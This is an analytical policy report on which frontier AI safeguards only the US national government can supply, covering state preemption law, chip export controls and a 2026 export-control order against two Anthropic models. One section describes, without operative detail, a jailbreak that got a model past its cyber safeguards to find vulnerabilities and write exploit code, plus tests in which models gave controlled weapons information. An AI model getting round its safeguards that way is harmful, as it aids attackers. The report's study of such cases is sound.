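# Which frontier AI safeguards only a national government can provide, and which US states and foreign regulators can supply

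## What it means for one government to stand in for another

Frontier AI safeguards are the rules, tests and controls that governments use to reduce the chance of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. The US national government, US states and foreign governments all do some of this work, but their powers differ greatly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they look for and address catastrophic risks in their models. A developer that fails to publish one faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

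California cannot decide whether a shipment of advanced chips may go to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore. The shipment needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the rule depends on where the buyer is headquartered, wherever the chips are going, and a commentary on the legal news service Mondaq gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples. California also cannot show a developer secret intelligence about, for example, a foreign group trying to steal its models, because the federal government holds that intelligence and decides who sees it.

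A *safety function* is a task that reduces the risk from frontier AI, whoever performs it. Examples include testing a model, stopping its release and warning its developer about spies. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, and its *home government* is the national government of the country where it has its headquarters and staff. A *substitute* is a state or foreign body that can perform all or part of a safety function when the home government does not.

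One government can stand in for another by doing the same task, even if it has no equivalent agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). If CAISI closed, whoever took over its testing would need access to the same models before release and would need to know what to look for.

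A home government can fail by dropping a function or by abusing it. Another government can help mainly in the first case, because it can supply a missing safeguard but usually can't cancel an order that the home government was entitled to give. For example, CSIS recounts that on June 12, 2026, the federal government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. No state could have lifted that order, whether or not it was wise.

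### What a safety function needs

A function may need up to five things: legal authority, access to secret information, power over the actor or the border, technical capacity, and speed. Few functions need all five.

Some functions don't require legal authority, the right to give an order and punish disobedience. CSIS notes that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access, so in principle a state agency or a foreign institute could ask developers for the same thing. It would have less leverage, though, because a developer that turns down a federal request has to think about export licences and federal contracts, which it wouldn't have to do if a California agency asked.

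Secret information is harder for states to get. They have no foreign intelligence services, and they see federal secrets only on federal terms. The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set those terms in a single programme for state, local, tribal and private bodies. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* explained that a governor may see classified material without a background check after signing a non-disclosure agreement, unless the federal official in charge of clearances finds disqualifying conduct. Courthouse News reported that access normally stops at the "Secret" level, that a governor cannot delegate it, and that the papers generally stay with the federal government. A governor who learns something alarming this way cannot pass it on to the state's own AI office, let alone to a company. Foreign governments are better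 placed, since several have their own intelligence services.

Reach is a government's power to act against the company, the people or the goods involved. California has considerable reach because several leading developers have their headquarters there. A foreign regulator has reach because companies must follow its rules to sell in its market. Neither can hold back a container at a US port, which only federal officers can do.

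Technical capacity covers the people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, and the computing power and secure buildings they need. It is scarce everywhere, and public bodies compete with the developers to hire these people.

Speed matters most in an emergency. The June directive took effect by executive decision. SB 53 is slower. It gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident (24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger), and the state can collect a penalty only after its Attorney General brings a civil action. A lawsuit that takes a year is a reasonable way to punish a company for a missing document, but it can't stop a release that is days away.

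### Legal bars, shortages and three verdicts

A government may be unable to provide a safeguard because it lacks either the legal authority or the capacity. Money and staff can remedy a lack of capacity. For example, a state with no model testers can vote the funds to hire some and rent the computing power. But spending can't give a state legal authority it lacks, such as power over exports.

Legal bars are sometimes lifted, but only by the government that holds the power. Nuclear energy is the best American precedent. The federal government began with a monopoly over nuclear technology, and in 1959 Congress allowed states to take over the regulation of certain nuclear materials so long as their rules were "coordinated and compatible" with federal ones (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). This route is hard to rely on for AI because it needs the national government's cooperation,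 and people look for a substitute when that cooperation has gone.

A lack of secret information or reach is a shortage for some governments and a bar for others. A moderately powerful country could build up an intelligence service over decades or gain reach by joining a trade bloc, but an American state can do neither.

Any safety function can therefore receive one of three verdicts. It has a *full* substitute if another government has the authority and reach to perform it for the same developers with roughly the same effect, even if that government has not yet done so or hired anyone to do it. It has a *partial* substitute if another government can do only some of the task, or can do it only for some developers, more slowly, or with weaker penalties. It has *no substitute* if it depends on something that other governments cannot get without the consent of the government that holds it. Partial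 substitutes vary widely, so a partial verdict always needs a note of what is missing.

### The constitutional rules in the United States

The legal limits on American states come mostly from the Constitution, but states start with a general power to govern, including to protect health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court calls this the "police power", and the federal government does not have it. Quarantine is the standard example, and states have confined the sick since the founding without federal permission. Frazier and Langrée, in *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, note that a quarantine binds only people in or entering a community and directly lowers the risk there, and they doubt that a law on how companies develop AI fits this pattern. Still, states have often been the first to regulate something new. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce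 Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes how this happened in consumer protection, environmental rules and financial oversight, with Congress sometimes setting a single national standard later.

When Congress does legislate, its law prevails. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and lawyers call the resulting displacement of state law *preemption*. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, either because federal regulation fills a whole field or because the state law conflicts with the federal one. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, though Adkins and colleagues show that it applies this presumption inconsistently.

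Field preemption is the most drastic form, since it excludes even state rules that agree with the federal ones. Some state-law claims can still survive it. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but in *English v. General Electric* (1990) the Supreme Court allowed a state-law claim that a nuclear laboratory had retaliated against a whistleblower for reporting safety concerns. The justices accepted that such claims might influence a company's safety decisions, but held that the effect was not "direct and substantial" enough to put the claims inside the federal field. So a state may still be able to protect people who report a danger that it can no longer regulate.

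Congress had passed no comparable AI statute when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026. The California Legislature prepared for one anyway by writing SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

#### Foreign affairs

Preemption normally needs an act of Congress, but foreign relations are the main exception. The leading case is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). Justice David Souter's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, explains that European insurers had often never paid Jewish families for life insurance policies sold before and during the Second World War. A 1999 California law required any insurer doing business in the state to disclose every policy that it or a related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose its state licence.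 Meanwhile, President Clinton was negotiating with Germany, which agreed to a foundation with 10 billion marks for victims of German companies. Insurance claims were to go through a voluntary international commission. Stuart Eizenstat, a senior federal official, wrote to California that its law threatened the whole arrangement, but the state's insurance commissioner announced that he would enforce the law fully.

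The Court struck the law down by five votes to four. The agreements with Germany and other countries contained no clause displacing state law, and Congress had passed no statute on the point, but the Court held that a clear conflict with the President's policy was enough. Souter wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", and that it did not matter which approach would have worked better.

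Like much of SB 53, the law in *Garamendi* required disclosure. Souter thought California's interest was weak because the law singled out policies sold in Europe, to Europeans, at least 55 years earlier, and he contrasted it with a generally applicable state law on disclosure to investors. A duty on companies to describe the present risks of their own products looks far more like something states ordinarily regulate. But if a president made an agreement with another country on handling frontier models, a state law that interfered with the agreement would be in a weaker legal position, even without a vote in Congress. How much weaker is hard to predict, because the Court declined to decide whether a state law that touches foreign affairs can be struck down without any conflict. Saunders, in a critique of the ruling, complained that it left open whether states have any room to act in this area.

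#### Interstate and foreign commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The Supreme Court has long read this grant as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, and courts can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

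The recent test case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from animals kept in very tight confinement. The ban applied wherever the farm was, and most of the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. All nine justices refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws that control business elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), but they agreed on little else. Five thought that the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, and six thought that courts should go on weighing burdens against benefits, but the ban survived because no majority held both views. The justices did not settle what happens when two states make contradictory demands on the same company.

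That last point matters for AI because a developer can write two reports more easily than it can train two models. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier estimates that training a second frontier model just for California would cost a billion dollars, and he concludes that authority over model development belongs to Congress alone. His argument is much stronger against a state rule about training than against one about publishing documents.

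States have less room to act on foreign commerce. Los Angeles County taxed cargo containers owned by Japanese shipping companies at the same rate as everyone else's property. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Japan Line, Ltd v. County of Los Angeles* (1979) because it kept the nation from "speaking with one voice" in regulating foreign trade. According to Justia's *Foreign Commerce and State Powers*, the Court has generally been stricter with state taxes on foreign trade. A California licence for chip exports would therefore conflict with the federal licensing system, the President's foreign policy and the limit on burdening foreign commerce. A state has somewhat more freedom when it is only choosing what to buy for itself.

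### Which governments matter

None of these doctrines binds a foreign government. The European Union can demand documents from an American developer that sells in Europe, regardless of what Congress has enacted. CSIS found that EU rules already cover more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law. Limited reach and the prospect of retaliation by the developer's home government do constrain foreign regulators.

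The United States matters most because most frontier developers are based there. The developers of the leading open-weight models are based in China, so their home government is China's. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and run the models on their own computers. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the state, and the US federal government is not much better placed to order tests inside a laboratory in Hangzhou.

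Other governments matter because of the industries on their territory or the customers in their markets. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The European Union has few frontier developers, but no frontier developer wants to lose access to its market. A function that only a national government can perform may therefore belong to the Dutch, Taiwanese or Chinese government. For some links in the chip supply chain, American officials have to ask a foreign government for help, much as a governor has to ask Washington.

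## Export controls on chips and computing power

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Chips suit this kind of control better than most other parts of AI because they are physical objects, a frontier model needs thousands of them, and only a few factories can make them.

The US government justifies its chip controls mainly on military grounds. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since November 19, 2026, lists dangers that include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The controls are also an AI safeguard, because they limit how many organisations can train or run a dangerous model outside American regulators' jurisdiction.

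### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to send 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, which will rent them to a company in Beijing.

The exporter first classifies the item using BIS's list of controlled goods, which puts advanced chips under code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main test for a chip is its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest entry on the list starts.

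The next step is to check the destination. China belongs to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, and chips going there need a licence. Since November 19, chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed one, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion to forbidden buyers. Buyers in these five countries with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

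The exporter also has to check who the buyer is. BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary require a licence wherever the subsidiary operates. BIS also publishes an Entity List of companies that can receive most US goods only under a licence. In 2025 it extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

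Even if the Malaysian data centre has no Chinese owner, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will give a Chinese company a large amount of computing power over the internet. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking.

BIS then decides on the licence, usually after consulting the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Some applications face a presumption of denial, while others get case-by-case review. In January 2026 the government moved a group of chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) gives the limits for this group as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, and the B300 is far above the TPP limit. The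 conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to US customers. They also require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

An exporter who ignores these controls risks up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of $1 million per violation under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the deal. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods altogether, which may be the worst of these penalties for a foreign firm.

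### American control over goods made abroad

BIS can control the shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, even though it never enters the United States, because the *foreign direct product rule* applies US export controls to some foreign-made goods. A product needs a US licence if it meets the rule's performance and destination tests and is either the direct product of certain US software or technology or made in a plant whose major equipment is. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets the second condition, because designers use American software and factories in Taiwan use American machines.

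BIS has widened the rule several times. In December 2024 it extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, in a package that also covered chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). A month later it expanded the version of the rule for advanced chips, which now covers every destination in the world.

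A small share of American content does not normally bring a foreign product under US export law. The November rule removes that allowance for chips bound for the data centres it restricts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign company therefore cannot avoid the rule by building a controlled chip into a larger machine. It could avoid the rule by using no American technology, but no maker of leading AI chips can currently do that.

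### The rule of November 2026

Before November, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips it was barred from buying. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this guidance, if the chips stayed in Malaysia and only the results were sent to Beijing, no export had taken place.

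The new rule leaves much of that reading in place and controls the chips instead. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, or face export restrictions. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

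The threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips:

| Nvidia chip | Top speed, trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300, fastest version | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 201 |

The 1,000 B300s in the example come to 60 million TPP, five times the limit. An operator cannot get under the limit just by splitting the chips between buildings, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work for running a finished model for many separate users.

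BIS used the same document to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted countries and buyers. It also created the first export control on model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), this control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 758 H100s, running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed, would need over ten years to perform that many operations. The November threshold therefore applies to data centres much too small to train a frontier model in a useful time.

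The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the entry for model weights, 4E091, is no longer on the export control list. No other entry specific to model weights has replaced it, but officials can still use export law against a model, as they did in the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models.

BIS announced the rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the "interim final" form let officials skip the usual public comment period before the rule took effect. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) disclosed in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen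 a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The White House can remove a control as quickly as it imposed this one.

#### What Congress has added

A statute would be harder to undo. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow but not oblige BIS to require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. That power would cover chips that never leave the United States. Chinese companies can currently build data centres in America and use them from abroad legally, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* listed the bill in early December among legislation still to come.

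Members of Congress have also tried to attach chip provisions to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. In October 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Negotiators removed it that December. BIS's January 2026 licence conditions contain a milder version of the idea, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not divert factory capacity from American buyers.

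### Why a US state cannot do this

No US state can replace any of these steps. States have no customs borders, and the Constitution forbids them to tax imports or exports without the consent of Congress. Hiring more inspectors would not free California from the limits on state action in foreign commerce and foreign affairs. States are even less able to replicate the foreign direct product rule, which depends on foreign companies' fear of losing access to the whole American technology industry.

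A state also has no leverage over countries that tolerate evasion. In the November rule, BIS warned these countries that it might restrict their imports, downgrade their status in the export system or put their companies on the Entity List. These threats matter to Singapore because the US government controls access to American goods and to the American market.

States can regulate data centres within their borders. Virginia or Texas could require all data centres to verify the identity of every customer, which might expose some Chinese use of chips inside the United States. A state that banned Chinese customers, however, would be making foreign policy and would invite the kind of challenge that succeeded in *Garamendi*. States are *no substitute* for the federal government on export control itself.

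### What other national governments can do

Foreign governments have their own borders and export laws, and several control a part of the chip supply chain that the United States lacks.

The Netherlands has the strongest position because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence, and in 2023 it extended licensing to some of ASML's older machines. Japan, whose companies make many of the other tools and materials, began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. Both governments acted after long American pressure, but the controls are now part of Dutch and Japanese law and would remain in force if the US changed its policy.

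These controls limit the chips that China can make in future years, but they don't affect finished Nvidia chips on their way to Malaysia. Taiwan matters more for those, because its government could in principle stop most of them at its own border. It has already used this power against particular buyers, adding Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted companies in June 2025. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, so refusing exports that Washington wanted to allow would be a large risk.

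Chips are bought and sold in Singapore and Malaysia. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where the servers would end up. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips. Local police and customs officers can inspect a warehouse in Johor, but American officials need their help to do so. Both governments also earn money from data centres, which limits their enthusiasm for enforcing export controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the November rule.

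If the United States gave up its chip controls, other governments together could partly replace them. The controls on chipmaking tools would hold up best. Controls on finished chips would depend mostly on Taiwan, and limits on remote access would need action by every country with large data centres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for joint export lists, works by consensus and includes Russia, so these countries would have to coordinate outside it.

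Foreign governments could do less about an American control that was too strict or badly aimed. Even ASML's best machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so the United States can block Dutch exports that the Dutch government would approve.

### How well the controls work

Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s, enough for more than a thousand data centres at the November threshold.

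Part of their evidence is public trade data. China reports imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. This gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records only their next stop. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in the Chinese figures, and it may be an ordinary server that needs no licence. Prices are better evidence, because the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, about what an AI server costs. Licensed sales probably don't explain these shipments, since the January 2026 policy applies to exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues put this visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026 and think re-exports from the United States are a larger source still. SemiAnalysis keeps much of the underlying data for paying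 customers, so outsiders can check the trade figures more easily than the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

An earlier estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was lower. In 2025 it estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods, and both are inferred because there are no public records of smuggled chips.

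The quantities in court cases are much smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network, run partly through a Texas company, that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, could be a far bigger case. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, and CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but this is unproven, and renting chips to Chinese customers from Singapore was generally lawful at the time.

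Enforcement is thin for an industry of this size. In 2025 the same think tank found that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Confusion over the rules also made evasion easier. The Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies into a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not confirm that it did until May 2026. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap, though Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap.

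The controls have still made chips harder to get. A week before the new rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million, and that Nvidia's partners had to keep at least 51% of their rental business non-Chinese. Since then, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and some banks have put loans on hold. These are early reactions, and companies may find ways around the rule once they have studied it.

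### Whether delay is worth having

Critics argue that chip controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Export controls cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability each year. Chinese labs may adapt by training their models at home and running them abroad, according to a SemiAnalysis suggestion relayed by AIAIAI.FYI. In the longer term, every restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, which the United States could not control.

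Defenders of the controls accept most of this but reply that the controls still delay Chinese developers. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer users, even if its researchers are excellent. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. The estimated 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips that have reached China is also modest by American standards. The first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, while the smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many owners.

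The defenders have the stronger case that controls slow Chinese developers down. It is less clear that the delay makes anyone safer. It does if the leading countries and companies use the time to test their models, secure their weights and agree on limits. If they only race further ahead, the main effect is to change who builds the most dangerous systems first. The delay also depends on steady US policy, but the same administration relaxed the rules on selling H200s to China in January 2026 and tightened those on renting chips in November.

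## Emergency powers to stop or commandeer a model

Chip controls take effect over years, so a government that wants to stop a model already in use needs a faster power. Congress has never written one for AI. In June 2026 the US government instead used export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time officials had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

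### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The government learned of their report.

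Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, which broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The requirement covered foreign persons living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

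Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access in the middle of an evaluation.

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed under the ban. The government removed the remaining controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1, so accounts differ on whether the episode lasted 18 or 19 days.

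The order also put pressure on Anthropic's competitors. They had just seen a rival lose its best product, which gave them good reason to accept government limits on their own releases. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

#### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Rozenshtein relays the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control only after the company refused.

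Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic then published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that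 it blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but its claims are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report and access to the older models could check them. The government has not published a rebuttal. Based on the public evidence, this jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do. Officials may have had secret reasons to worry, such as a foreign group already using the technique. But they lifted the order after a software fix, which suggests the jailbreak itself was their main concern.

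### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments, so the requirement binds the company as soon as the letter arrives. BIS used one in April 2025 to require Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters usually concern specific foreign buyers and BIS often follows them with a public rule. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world, as Lutnick's did.

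#### The provisions cited

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That section is a poor match for an order that also cut off Canadians and Britons, and Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use.

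The other comes from the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. This fits better, since one example of an interim control in the Act is telling a person that they need a licence. But Congress also set a process for deciding which technologies count as emerging, with review by several agencies and public notice. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed it. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access.

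#### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls apply only to exports, so the order's legality depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The regulations cover items sent abroad and *deemed exports*, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country, so letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco read controlled source code counts as exporting it to Canada.

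This rule probably covers an employee who works directly with model weights, because the weights are the technology. An ordinary user sends prompts and receives replies over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Its older guidance on rented computing power also suggests that export law doesn't cover remote use, and the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if it did.

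The government's best answer is *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, then giving it access arguably transfers the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should bring access to a model under that rule when it doesn't do so for ordinary software.

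A narrower theory treats each reply as a possible export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four US developers plain questions about weapons, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under US arms-export rules, though nobody built the items to check the information. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

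That theory is persuasive for individual replies, and it would justify requiring Anthropic to block certain kinds of answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which answers worried him. The order therefore had a sound basis for covering foreign employees with direct access to the weights, but a weak one for covering nearly everyone else.

#### Legion Legaltech v. United States

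Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also said it would seek an injunction while the case continued. The company's main claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

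People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from that law. Challengers such as Legion must instead show that officials acted entirely outside their statutory authority or violated the Constitution, which is much harder.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. The case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether access is an export. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, though they can continue if the government is likely to reimpose it. Lutnick's statement that he might change the licence requirements again would help Legion make that argument.

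### The Defense Production Act

The June order could stop foreigners from using a model but could not make Anthropic hand one over. The main federal power to compel supply comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The DPA gives the president several powers over private industry, some of which courts and companies accept much more readily than others.

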